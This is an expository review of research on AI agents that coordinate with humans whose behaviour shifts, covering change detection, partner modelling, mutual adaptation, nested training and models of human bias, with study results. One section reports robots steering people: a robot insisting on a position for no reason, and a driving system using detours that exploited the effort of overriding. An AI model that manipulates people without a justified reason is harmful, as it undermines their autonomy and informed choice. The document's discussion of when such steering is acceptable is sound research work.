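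The agent keeps a table with one row for each type and one column for each recent time step. Each entry is the probability that a teammate of that type would have taken the action observed at that step. While the teammate chases one prey, the high values tend to stay in one row, and after a switch they move to another. A convolutional neural network learns to recognise this shift. With six prey, it has 31 possible outputs, one for each ordered pair of old and new types and one for no change. If the network detects a change, the agent restarts its inference from that point.

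The network was right 88% of the time with a window of 20 steps, 72% with 16, 53% with 14 and 22% with 10. Teams using the two shortest windows took longer to catch their prey than teams whose agent ignored the possibility of change. False alarms are one likely reason, since each makes the agent discard good evidence. The short windows also slowed teams whose teammate never switched, but with the 20-step window such teams did as well as those whose agent ignored change.

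The longer window delays detection because the network places a change point in the middle of the window. With 20 steps, the agent learns of a switch about ten steps after it happened. Ravula and colleagues trained the network on switches far enough apart that no window contained two. All the switches were simulated and each took the teammate from one known type to another, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with a person who changes gradually or does something new.

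### Predicting the next strategy

Change-point detection responds only after a change. If the changes follow a pattern, an agent can learn the pattern and prepare for the next one. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, developed a method called LILI for partners who meet repeatedly. It describes a partner's strategy during interaction $i$ by a short list of numbers, $z^i$, which the agent never observes directly (hence "latent"). The strategy stays constant within an interaction and then changes according to

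$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i),$$

where $\tau^i$ is the agent's record of the states, actions and rewards in interaction $i$, and $f$ is the rule of change.

The agent learns this rule with two neural networks. An encoder turns the record of the last interaction into eight numbers. A decoder uses those numbers to predict the result of each of the agent's actions in the next interaction, including the reward. These predictions can be accurate only if the eight numbers capture what the partner is about to do, so nobody has to label the partner's strategies. The agent's policy also takes the eight numbers as input.

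In one simulation, the agent landed a spacecraft on a pad it couldn't see. The pad alternated between two places regardless of what the agent did, and the agent learned to anticipate the move. Across four simulated tasks, LILI did better than earlier methods and nearly as well as an agent told the hidden strategy.

Xie and colleagues also trained a robot arm to block shots in air hockey. The striker, another robot, always aimed away from where the arm had last blocked a shot. When trained by reinforcement learning without a model of the striker's strategy, the arm learned to guard one half of the table and blocked 44% of the last 100 shots, compared with 91% when trained with LILI.

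One human expert then took the striker's place and followed the same rule about where to aim. The ordinary learner blocked 18 of 40 shots, and a simplified LILI that didn't try to influence the striker's later choices blocked 29. The full version was too brittle to use with people because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when human shots were less precise. The result is encouraging, but the expert changed aim according to a rule the robot had already learned, so the experiment tested whether the robot could cope with human shots, not with the ways people change of their own accord. Xie and colleagues had planned a study with more than ten participants, but pandemic restrictions on their laboratory prevented it.

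LILI also learns a single rule for how partners change, but two people may respond differently to the same experience. For instance, one might abandon a method after a single failure and the other after five. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) therefore has the agent consider several past interactions, so that it can adjust to partners who change in different ways.

Another restriction is that the strategy has to stay constant during an interaction. *A behavioural transformer for effective collaboration* removes this restriction with BeTrans, a method based on the type of neural network used in language models. At every time step, BeTrans uses the last 25 steps to update its estimate of the partner's hidden state. The test was a simulated game in which a robot and a partner pass a ball back and forth. The simulated person's aim depended on a fixed personal preference, the previous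 episode and the person's own previous action. The weights of these influences differed from person to person, so the simulation combined individual differences with slow and fast change.

When behaviour changed only between episodes, LILI and BeTrans both learned to play perfectly, though BeTrans learned faster. Only BeTrans learned to play perfectly when behaviour changed within episodes. Its lead was also larger when the person's choices depended on the previous ten episodes. Perfect play was possible because the simulated people were completely predictable from their history, which real people would not be. Predicting the simulated people helped only when the ball travelled quickly compared with the number of places it might go. With more time, the robot could wait to see where the ball went, and even the method without a human model played perfectly.

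### Following changes of task

In a kitchen, a person's behaviour often changes because they have switched tasks. Someone who stops loading onions and starts delivering soup will act differently in dozens of states. An agent that models each state separately would have to relearn the person's behaviour in all of them, whereas one that can recognise the new task may be able to adapt after seeing only a few actions.

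Wang and colleagues applied this idea to Overcooked. Their agent has a model of each of several tasks, such as putting onions in a pot or delivering soup, and a separate policy trained to complement each one. It records the person's last 20 actions, calculates how likely those actions are under each task, and switches to the policy with the best expected result. A category called "others", modelled as a player who moves at random, covers behaviour that fits none of the tasks.

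At the start of a game, the agent also relies on what it learned in earlier games. The weight of that older belief after $t$ steps is $\rho^t$. With $\rho = 0.9$ it falls to 12% after 20 steps, and with $\rho = 0.99$ it is still 82%. As with the window for the cook at the counter, the best queue length lies between too little evidence and too much history. In Cramped Room, 20 actions worked better overall than 5, 10 or 50. It is a coincidence that this is close to the cook's best window of 17, since the drift in that example was invented. The queue doesn't remove old evidence completely, because the published formula multiplies each new score by the belief from the step before. After a long stretch of one task, the agent could therefore still be slow to accept a switch.

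The researchers tested the agent with scripted partners who changed task every two games, every game, every 200 steps or every 100 steps. It usually scored higher than agents trained through self-play, with a partner population or with a cloned human model. The agent trained with the cloned model did much worse. But the new agent had trained with scripts from the same set, while the cloned model imitated people, so the comparison can't separate the effect of switching from the effect of meeting an unfamiliar partner.

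In a kitchen called Soup Coordination, an agent with three listed tasks and the "others" category averaged 669 points with poorly trained partners. Without "others" it averaged 40, presumably because it had to treat aimless behaviour as one of the three tasks. A person who is learning or losing concentration will also do things that fit none of the listed tasks.

Wang and colleagues then tested their agent with 25 volunteers, nearly all of them new to Overcooked, who each played in one of four kitchens. The agent scored significantly higher in 9 of 12 comparisons with the other agents. This is much better evidence than results from a single air hockey player, but the study didn't control or measure when the volunteers changed task. The results therefore support the agent as a whole but don't show how much of its advantage came from following those changes.

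### Inferring goals and intentions

A list of tasks can't capture a change in priorities within the same task, such as when a player becomes more cautious after a mistake. In *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the agent estimates its partner's reward, meaning how much the partner values each of several aims. The method, STUN, starts with demonstrations by players whose rewards are known and gives the most weight to rewards whose demonstrations resemble a new partner's behaviour. The agent's policy takes the estimated reward as an input and has been trained with many different rewards, so the agent can adapt immediately without further training.

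For example, in one simulated game, predators chased a group of prey, half of which the agent controlled. The other prey differed in how much they valued safety and exploration, and they changed their behaviour every 20 epochs (periods of play). STUN adapted fairly quickly, within 5 to 10 epochs, but this was still a quarter to half of the time between changes. The partners in this game and in tests based on the video game StarCraft were all programs, and rewards did not change in the StarCraft comparisons.

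Knowing that a partner wants to deliver soup doesn't reveal which soup they will fetch next. Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, in *High-Level Human Intention Learning for Cooperative Decision-Making*, illustrate the problem with a rescue team, where people may change their plans if a job looks dangerous or beyond their abilities. Their method infers which subtask a person is heading for from the person's movements alone, without seeing the actions that produced them. If $p_k(j)$ is the probability of subtask $j$ after $k$ steps and $x_k$ is the person's position, then

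$$p_{k+1}(j) \propto P(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, j)\, p_k(j).$$

*Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that plans with these probabilities directly. The agent's policy takes as input a belief state, which combines both players' positions, the list of finished subtasks and the probability of each intention. The agent can therefore choose an action that works reasonably well for several possible intentions, instead of assuming the most likely one is correct.

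The test used a maze with nine subtasks and a simulated person who usually took the best step towards the current subtask. If two subtasks are equally likely and lie in opposite directions, one step to the right raises the probability of the one on the right to about 97%. When the person finishes a subtask, the agent stops relying on the person's earlier movements and simulates which subtask the person would reach next. In the main experiments, it gave this forecast half the weight and divided the other half equally among the remaining subtasks, in case the person chose less sensibly.

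Inferring the person's intention improved the score very little. The belief-state agent averaged 776.07 points when it was told the true intention, 775.21 when it inferred it and 773.42 when it had no information. The agent lost 2 points per step, so knowing the true intention saved it the equivalent of little more than one step. Planning made a bigger difference. An agent that inferred intentions in the same way but treated the most likely one as certain averaged 763.13, less than the belief-state agent scored with no information. This maze may offer few chances to benefit from knowing the person's plan, since either player can complete any subtask alone. Intentions should matter more in a kitchen like Forced Coordination.

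The method also assumes that people change intention only when a subtask is finished. If someone walks three steps towards one goal and then turns back, the agent needs enough new evidence to outweigh those three steps, just as it would without change-point detection. All the experiments used a simulated person.

Tiredness and lapses of attention fit less easily into any of these methods, because a person may keep the same goal but pursue it less reliably. Lin and colleagues' human model has a setting for this, $q$, the share of steps on which the person deliberately takes the best action rather than acting at random. Lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.6 reduced the scores of all the agents they compared, because erratic movements take longer and reveal less about where someone is going. But $q$ stayed fixed during each test, whereas a tiring person's $q$ would fall during the game. An agent that didn't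 allow for this could mistake a careless step for a change of plan.

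## What happens when the human adapts to the agent?

Suppose each cook in recordings of human pairs fetches about half the dishes. A designer trains a model to imitate this behaviour, then trains an agent to play with the model. The agent learns to fetch dishes faster than any person can, so after a few games its human partner leaves the dishes alone and concentrates on onions. Although the model was accurate for the recorded players, it is wrong about the same people once they play with the agent trained with it.

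The human policy therefore depends on the agent's policy $\pi_A$ and should be written $\pi_H(h \mid s; \pi_A)$. Recordings of human pairs show only how people act when their partner is another person. A designer can record people with the new agent and retrain, but that produces another agent, to which people may respond differently. The process settles only when another round of training changes neither the agent nor people's behaviour, which may never happen.

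### Two partners who keep missing each other

In the simplest example, a person and an agent each choose convention A or B in every round, and they earn a point if their choices match. They start with different choices, and each then copies what the other did in the previous round. As a result, they swap choices every round and never earn a point.

| Round | Person | Agent | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
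| 1 | A | B | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | 0 |
| 3 | A | B | 0 |

They miss every time, although each is playing the best response to the other's last choice.

Now let the person switch after a miss with probability $\alpha$ and the agent with probability $\beta$. They match in the next round if exactly one of them switches, which has probability

$$\alpha(1-\beta) + \beta(1-\alpha) = \alpha + \beta(1-2\alpha).$$

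If both always switch, the probability of matching in the next round is zero. If the agent holds its choice ($\beta = 0$), the probability is $\alpha$, so a person who always adapts will match the agent in the next round. If the person never adapts, holding never works, so the agent should switch. An agent that tosses a coin to decide has a probability of one half whatever the person does, and needs two more rounds on average. Doing better requires knowing whether $\alpha$ is above or below one half.

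A player who can see the other's move before choosing can also end the cycle by waiting and then copying that move. But the players get nothing done if they both wait or if they insist on different conventions.

Learned agents do get caught in this cycle. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) paired agents trained by several existing methods with partners that also adapted, in a version of Overcooked with several recipes. The agents kept switching recipes and never settled on one.

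### The bounded-memory model

Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues proposed a way for a robot to estimate $\alpha$ in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*. In their example, a person and a robot carry a table through a door. The pair can turn the table so that the robot faces either the door or the room. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensor can then see the exit. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

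In the bounded-memory adaptation model, a mode is a way of doing the task. The model assumes that the person looks back over the last $k$ steps and works out which mode the robot has mostly followed. If that differs from the person's own mode, the person switches to the robot's with probability $\alpha$, called adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. The robot doesn't know $\alpha$, so it assigns a probability to each of five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and revises these probabilities as it watches the person.

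If all five values are equally likely at first, the average is 0.5. When the person refuses to switch, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by $1-\alpha$ and rescales, and the average falls to 0.25. After a second refusal it is about 0.17. Whether the robot should keep insisting depends on what is at stake. In simulations for *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) gave the better position a value of 20 and the worse one 15, and reduced the value by 10% for each step of delay. With those numbers, giving way at once earns 15. Insisting earns 20 if the person switches, and 13.5 if the robot has to give way a step later. If $p$ is the probability that the person switches, insisting is better when

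$$20p + 13.5(1-p) > 15,$$

or when $p$ is above about 23%. The robot should therefore insist again after one refusal and give way after two. (This ignores the chance that both switch at the same moment.)

The main experiments are in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017). In an online study, 69 people clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The researchers encouraged them to prefer the worse position and left out anyone who chose the better one. Of those whose robot estimated their adaptability, 57% ended up using the better position, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. A third robot always kept to the better position, so everyone had to adapt to it, but people rated it less trustworthy than the robot that estimated adaptability and could give way.

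In a pilot with 30 people and $k = 1$, the person and robot switched back and forth like the two pedestrians in 23% of cases. When someone tried the robot's mode and then returned to their own, the robot had just moved to the person's mode. With a memory of one step, the robot inferred that the person was following its lead, whereas with $k = 3$ it correctly inferred that they were going back to an old preference.

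The model treats $\alpha$ as a fixed trait, but a later experiment suggests that the robot's behaviour changes it. Fifty-eight people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a corridor. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% also refused to change sides in the corridor. They had seen the robot give in, and some explained that they expected it to do so again. Of those who had adapted to the robot with the table, only half did so in the corridor. The link between the two tasks was weak: behaviour in the first explained about 12% of the variation in the second. But the participants' explanations suggest that a robot that gives way can teach people to hold out next time, an effect the model leaves out.

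### Why no agent can adapt to everyone

If a person remembers only the last $k$ steps, an agent can try each convention for somewhat more than $k$ steps and see how the person responds. Without such a limit, no learning method can cooperate reliably with every possible adaptive partner, as Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*.

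In their proof, Alice and Bob repeat a game forever. Each picks one of $N$ actions, and Alice earns 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't. She knows these payoffs but not Bob's strategy, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Her regret is how much higher her long-run average would have been if she had played the best single action from the start and Bob had reacted to that.

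Loftin and Oliehoek consider only forgiving partners, whom they call open-ended. Once Alice commits to an action for good with such a partner, her long-run average payoff doesn't depend on what she did before. Without this restriction, Bob could punish one early mistake forever, and the result would be easy to prove but not very interesting.

Alice still can't be sure of succeeding. If her method eventually settles on one action, Bob can play at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he always matches her if she plays the action she was least likely to settle on, and otherwise keeps playing at random. She has probably settled on a different action, so she gets a match about one time in $N$ and never discovers that another action would have matched every time.

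If her method never stops exploring, Bob can play at random whenever she starts a new action and match her only after she has kept to it for longer than she is likely to. Any action would work if she kept to it, but she always switches too soon. A method that chooses randomly between settling and exploring is vulnerable to one of these two versions of Bob.

For any game of this kind with at least three actions, and any learning method, there is therefore an open-ended partner that causes a regret of at least

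$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right]^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as close to zero as one likes. The bound is about 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches one half as the number of actions grows.

This is a worst case in a game that never ends, and Bob's strategy is designed around Alice's method. If Alice's method mixes settling and exploring, Bob's strategy may be impossible to compute, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable method could succeed with every computable open-ended partner. People are not out to frustrate their partners in this way, but some natural learners also break the assumptions behind earlier guarantees. One example is a partner who plays the best response to everything Alice has done so far, counting all rounds equally. After 100 rounds of A, such a partner needs more than 100 rounds of B before changing, so no trial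 period fixed in advance is long enough for every history.

To address the problem, Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt only in ways that make sense given their beliefs. One version assumes that Bob chooses the simplest strategy that does as well as possible given his beliefs about Alice. Another uses a cognitive hierarchy, an idea from economics in which a level-0 player follows a fixed strategy, a level-1 player adapts to level-0 players, and each higher level responds to the levels below it. They left finding a learning method with guarantees under these assumptions to later work.

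### NestRL and training in levels

Biswas and colleagues turned the idea of levels into a training method, NestRL. They tested it in a divided Overcooked kitchen with three recipes, all of which need one ingredient from each side. The two cooks have 40 steps to deliver one dish and can't talk. They play five of these episodes per round, so they can learn from earlier attempts.

The level-0 players are three scripts that each make only one recipe. A level-1 player trains with all three scripts and has to work out which one it is playing with. The level-2 agent, which is meant to play with people, trains with ten level-1 players. At each stage the lower-level players are frozen, so they can still respond to their partner during a game but their policies no longer change. The agent uses a neural network with memory to summarise the games so far in a short list of numbers, and chooses its actions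 based on this summary and what it can currently see.

The aim of freezing is to prevent private signals, such as using a particular step to the left to mean "carrots". Biswas and colleagues define a signalling convention as one that depends on an arbitrary signal with no role in the task and is incompatible with every other convention. Their theorem states that nested training produces no such conventions at any level, under three assumptions:

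1. The level-0 players are designed by hand and use no private signals.
2. Each learner ends up with a policy that earns the highest possible average reward with its training partners. There are at least two of these partners, each equally likely to appear, and some policy that remembers past play forms a convention with every one of them.
3. The training partners stay frozen.

The argument starts from the fact that one policy can do as well as possible with every training partner. Any policy with the highest average must then also do as well as possible with each partner, because falling short with one would lower the average. The learner can therefore form a convention with partners who use no private signals, so it can't be using a signalling convention, which by definition would fail with them. The same reasoning then applies to the next level.

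The second assumption is hard to satisfy. Reinforcement learning seldom finds the best policy, and an agent that spends several steps working out its partner's recipe may get less reward than if it had known the recipe from the start. The theorem also doesn't predict how well the agent will do with people. It explains why nested training should discourage private signals, but evidence that the training works has to come from experiments.

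Biswas and colleagues trained each of six agent designs twice, once with the scripts and once with level-1 players. The main comparison paired the agents with ten level-1 partners they hadn't encountered, chosen because these partners coordinated poorly with the training partners.

| Design | Success after training with scripts | Success after nested training |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |
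| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

PACE learns to identify its training partner and receives a bonus reward for acting in ways that make identification easier. Generalist has a memory but no separate model of its partner. LIAM predicts what its partner sees and does, and LIAMX also remembers earlier episodes. LILI learned to anticipate shots in air hockey.

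Every design improved, though the researchers report a significant improvement across partners for only four of them (NestRL, Generalist, LIAM and LIAMX). Three other designs did better than NestRL's own after nested training, so the improvement came mainly from the choice of training partners. Some of it is to be expected, because the same procedure produced both the test partners and the partners used in nested training. But the approach also worked in a grid game where two players have to collect a piece of fruit together. In that game, NestRL succeeded in 86% of episodes with unfamiliar adaptive partners, compared with 58% for the best alternative, and it still succeeded in 94% of episodes with scripted partners.

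Biswas and colleagues also trained pairs of agents together. These agents always succeeded with their own partner but only 18.75% of the time with agents from other training runs. They often failed even when both agents had settled on the same recipe, which suggests that they also depended on signals or timing. After nested training, the six designs lost between 4.9 and 27.7 percentage points with unfamiliar partners. The comparison is somewhat biased towards nested training, because only its unfamiliar partners had learned to adapt to others.

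### Agents that lead or probe

The agents learned to wait or lead without being programmed to do either. When paired with a script, the level-1 players committed to a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 agent, which had trained with these players, committed before its partner in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 23% to 46% for agents trained only with scripts. When it led, the first ingredient its partner picked up belonged to the same recipe 84% of the time. This fits the two-convention game, where one player has to lead and the other has to follow. But the level-2 agent was not significantly more successful when it led than when it followed, so leading may explain only part of its advantage.

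Leading fails if the partner can't follow. In a larger kitchen with six recipes, each partner could make only two of them, and the agent didn't know which. It learned to find out by picking up an ingredient, holding it and watching the partner. Partners who could use the ingredient typically responded after 12 steps, and those who couldn't picked up something else after 29. The agent succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with 28% to 41% for designs trained with scripts. But when the first ingredient was wrong for the partner, the agent switched in 61% of episodes, and only 21% of those ended in a delivery.

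A large language model did better in the first kitchen and much worse in the second. Biswas and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 a written description of the game and a set of ready-made actions such as "chop", with no training on this task. It succeeded in 89% of episodes in the first kitchen, where partners could make everything, but only 33% in the second, where they couldn't. Its success rate in the second kitchen rose from 16% in the first episode to 46% in the fifth, so it learned about its partners, but slowly.

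### NestRL with people

Twenty-five people then played two rounds with NestRL and two with PACE. They delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Results with NestRL improved over the five episodes of a round, while results with PACE stayed about the same. People also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated its adaptation to them 4.42 out of 7, compared with 2.56 for PACE.

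This is good evidence that NestRL works better with people than an agent trained only with scripts. It doesn't show that NestRL's design is better than PACE's, because the PACE agent in this study hadn't had nested training. In simulation, PACE performed as well as NestRL once it had that training. The study also left out the language model.

Each person spent less than seven minutes with each agent and had only three recipes to choose from. That was enough time to agree on a dish, but not for the slower changes that come with practice. Nested training also assumes that people adapt by reasoning about their partner, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes don't. Someone who repeats whatever worked last time, or who decides to lead when the agent is also leading, may not behave like any level-1 player. If both insist on leading, they could get stuck like two people in a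 corridor when neither steps aside.

### When people do the adapting

Human adaptation can also make the agent's job easier. In the two-convention game, an agent that never changes its convention will match any person whose $\alpha$ is above zero after $1/\alpha$ further rounds on average, or two rounds if the person switches half the time. The agent doesn't need a model of the person, provided its own convention is reasonable.

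Something similar may have happened in Team Space Fortress, where people playing with a fixed agent caught up with those whose agent adapted. It is harder to learn how a partner behaves when that behaviour keeps changing, so an agent's attempts to adapt can interfere with the person's. *Partner familiarity enhances performance in a manual precision task* reports that pairs of people also perform better when they are familiar with each other.

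People can adapt to an agent without copying it. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues describe how people who start with a mistaken idea of a robot's abilities learn what it can do and change their actions accordingly. For example, a cook who finds that the agent never washes up may start doing it without taking on any of the agent's habits. The bounded-memory model can't represent this because it only lets the person keep their own mode or adopt the robot's. A good score also may not show how much of the adapting the person did.

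### When is it acceptable to steer people?

An agent that knows people will adapt can choose actions to change what they do. People can feel the table-carrying robot doing this when it pushes the other way, but it doesn't explain why. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues tested the effect of having it speak. With actions alone, 60% of people changed to the robot's preferred position. When the robot could also ask them to turn the table the other way, everyone did, and they trusted it about as much. When it said, "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% changed, which was not significantly more than with actions alone, and the researchers could not show that people still trusted it as much.

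The robot's claim was true, but people could not check it. One participant said, "he thinks that he knows better than me". The researchers contrast this with an earlier driving study, in which performance improved with explanations such as "There is an obstacle ahead", which a driver can check by looking up.

The case for steering is strongest when the agent has relevant information that the person lacks, both want the same result, and the agent gives way if the person insists. The table-carrying robot was designed to meet all three conditions. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) applies the same approach to tasks where the person gives directions but only the robot can move things. Teams did better than when the robot always followed the person's preference, and trust remained high.

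However, high trust doesn't settle whether the steering was justified. In another experiment with the corridor, the researchers had the robot insist on whichever side the person had said they preferred, purely to create a conflict. The robot had no better view or other good reason for its choice, yet 48% of the 65 participants still moved aside. People may therefore follow a robot that is wrong about as readily as one that is right. They may also do so without noticing, since *Becoming Team Members*, a study of how people and robots learn to work together, notes that partners often adapt to each other unconsciously. A spoken request at least makes it clear that the robot is trying to influence them, although in the table-carrying task everyone who heard one eventually gave way.

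## When one person acts differently in the same situation, is it noise?

Suppose a cook in Coordination Ring leaves the same counter ten times in one game, each time with empty hands and the same number of onions in the pots. The agent behaves the same way throughout. The cook goes left on four of the first five trips but on only two of the last five, and goes right on the rest.

The cook may prefer the left and occasionally go the other way by mistake. Each trip may depend on a hidden state, such as a plan to fetch a dish or a lapse of attention. The cook may have a systematic bias, perhaps underestimating how long soup takes to cook and so heading for the dishes too early with every batch. Or the cook may have switched to a new policy halfway through.

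An agent should respond differently in each case. If the cook is making slips, the agent can't predict each one, so it should rely on how often the cook goes each way. If the cook has a hidden plan, the agent should look for an early sign of that plan. If the cook is biased, the agent should expect the same mistake with the next batch. If the cook has changed policy, the agent should ignore the first five trips.

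### Why a few minutes of play may not be enough

Ten trips can't settle which explanation is right. If the cook goes left with probability 0.6 on every trip, this exact sequence has a probability of about 0.0012. If the chance of going left fell from 0.8 to 0.4 after the fifth trip, the sequence has a probability of about 0.0028. A change of policy therefore fits only 2.4 times as well, even though 0.8 and 0.4 were chosen to fit the record. With 40 trips split in the same proportions, it would fit about 32 times as well, but a three-minute game may not contain that many.

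A researcher can also easily find a hidden state that seems to explain every choice the cook makes. Suppose the researcher checks yes-or-no features of the game that have nothing to do with those choices. If yes and no are equally likely, each feature has a 1 in 512 chance of lining up perfectly with ten choices, so checking 500 features would turn up about one perfect match.

A real hidden state, meanwhile, looks like noise to a model that can't observe it. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, express this as

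$$H(A \mid S) \ge I(A; Z \mid S).$$

The left side measures how unpredictable the action $A$ is given only the state $S$. The right side measures how much that uncertainty would fall if the hidden factor $Z$ were also known. If the cook's plan completely determines the cook's direction, and both plans are equally common, each side equals one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. In robotics, the hidden factor may be an object that the person steering the robot can see but the robot's camera can't.

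### Mistakes that repeat

The usual model of slips is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ controls how reliably they choose the better action. With $\beta = 0$, every action is equally likely. With $\beta = 1$, a person choosing between two actions picks the better one 73% of the time if the values differ by 1 and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Mistakes that lose more reward are therefore rarer, which is reasonable. A designer who knows the reward can also use the model without recording anyone.

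Boltzmann rationality wrongly treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the shortest, but the person takes A four days in a row. Boltzmann rationality still predicts B for the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first. People tend to repeat their choices, from habit or because they keep making the same misjudgement.

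Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply the formula to whole policies instead of single actions:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J(\pi)\big),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that someone following policy $\pi$ can expect. This Boltzmann policy distribution is a starting belief about how the person behaves. The agent updates it by Bayes' rule after every action, and predicts the next action by averaging over the policies that remain plausible.

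An example with two routes, A and B, shows the difference. Each person has a usual route and follows it 95% of the time. At first, there is a 73% chance that a person's usual route is B, the shorter one. The predicted probability that the person takes A is then 29% on the first day, 84% after one day of A, and about 95% after four. Under Boltzmann rationality with the same preference for B, it would stay at 27%.

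A real game has far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the state and 1,000 random numbers as input. Each set of numbers stays fixed for a whole game and produces a different policy. Training favours policies that earn a high reward but also keeps them varied. The researchers then simulated games with 50,000 of these policies and trained another network to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far. This method doesn't require recordings of people, but the designer has to know the reward.

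They tested the predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of human pairs in three Overcooked kitchens. Boltzmann rationality predicted no better than chance in any kitchen. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained by behaviour cloning on other human games, although it learned about each player only from the three-minute game it was predicting.

Part of this result arises because most recorded actions in these games are "stay", so a model can score well just by predicting that. This is why even a version with no information about the reward appeared to rival the cloned model. When Laidlaw and Dragan left "stay" out, Boltzmann rationality did better but still trailed the other two models, and the policy distribution picked the right action slightly less often than the cloned model. The recordings do support the idea that people are consistent, since a setting that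 favoured consistent players predicted better in all three kitchens than one that allowed more randomness.

Agents trained with partners drawn from the policy distribution also did consistently better than those trained with a Boltzmann partner, and nearly as well as those trained with a cloned model. Giving the agents a memory of their partner's actions made little difference, possibly because agents with memory are hard to train. Memory may also have been of little use in the test, which used a human proxy instead of real people. The proxy chose its actions from the current state alone, so it was no more likely to make a mistake if it had made the same one before.

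Each simulated player also keeps one policy for the whole game. The method can therefore learn a repeated mistake, but it cannot represent a player who stops making it halfway through.

### A preference that reverses on the way

Some biases make people act against their own plans. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies "centaurs", pairs of a person and an AI system that act as a single decision-maker. In its example, a person who prefers a vegan restaurant to doughnuts sets off for the restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. Once close to the shop, the person goes in, and regrets it later.

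Hyperbolic discounting can produce this reversal. It multiplies the value of a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+kt)$, where a larger $k$ means more impatience. Suppose $k = 1$, the doughnut is worth 6, and the vegan meal is worth 10 but is three steps beyond the shop. Ten steps before the shop, the doughnut feels worth $6/11 \approx 0.55$ and the meal $10/14 \approx 0.71$, so the person plans to walk past. At the door, the doughnut feels worth 6 and the meal only $10/4 = 2.5$, so the person chooses the doughnut.

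Exponential discounting, which AI agents typically use, reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each step of delay. At 5% a step, the meal is worth 8.6 at the door and the doughnut 6, and the meal leads by the same proportion at any distance. An agent that assumes the person discounts this way has to treat the doughnut as a mistake and will expect them to walk past tomorrow, whereas the hyperbolic model predicts that they will stop again.

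Çelikok and colleagues simulated an AI system that drove the person to the restaurant. The person could override any move, but doing so took effort. The system didn't know how much effort it took or how impatient the person was, and had to infer both from the overrides. When overriding took almost no effort, the person always stopped for a doughnut. When it took a lot, the system could drive straight past the doughnut shop. At effort levels in between, the person overrode the direct route, and the system learned to take a detour two steps longer that avoided the shop. The person accepted the detour because saving two steps wasn't worth the effort of an override.

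In another simulation, a person had to find food and maintain a shelter. Each move had a 10% chance of failing, but the person believed that diagonal moves always failed and that other moves failed 55% of the time. Çelikok and colleagues report that the AI system inferred these beliefs within about ten steps. The pair then did better than the person alone, and better than a system that ignored what the person believed.

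These results show what an agent could gain from the right explanation, but not that it could find that explanation for a real person. All the people were simulated, and each behaved according to one of the models the system was considering. A real person might stop at the shop because of hunger, a friend inside or a change of mind about vegan food.

### What inconsistent demonstrations do to a robot

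Robotics researchers have measured how much inconsistency hurts learning by training robots on more and less consistent recordings of people steering a robot arm. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator with 300 by six operators of mixed skill. Their benchmark, robomimic, includes moving a can to a bin, fitting a square nut over a rod, and passing a hammer between two arms. They used behaviour cloning with and without a memory of recent observations.

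| Task | No memory, one operator | No memory, six operators | Memory, one operator | Memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 95.3% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Square nut | 78.7% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Hammer | 17.3% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% |

Without memory, the robot fitted the nut much less often after learning from the six operators than from one, even though it had 100 more demonstrations. Memory removed most of that gap. It also raised success on the hammer task from 17.3% to 71.3% when only one operator gave the demonstrations, so differences between people can't explain that gain. Much of what looked like noise in that operator's actions may therefore have depended on what had happened earlier. But on a task that involved hanging up a tool, memory reduced success from 29.3% to 19.3%.

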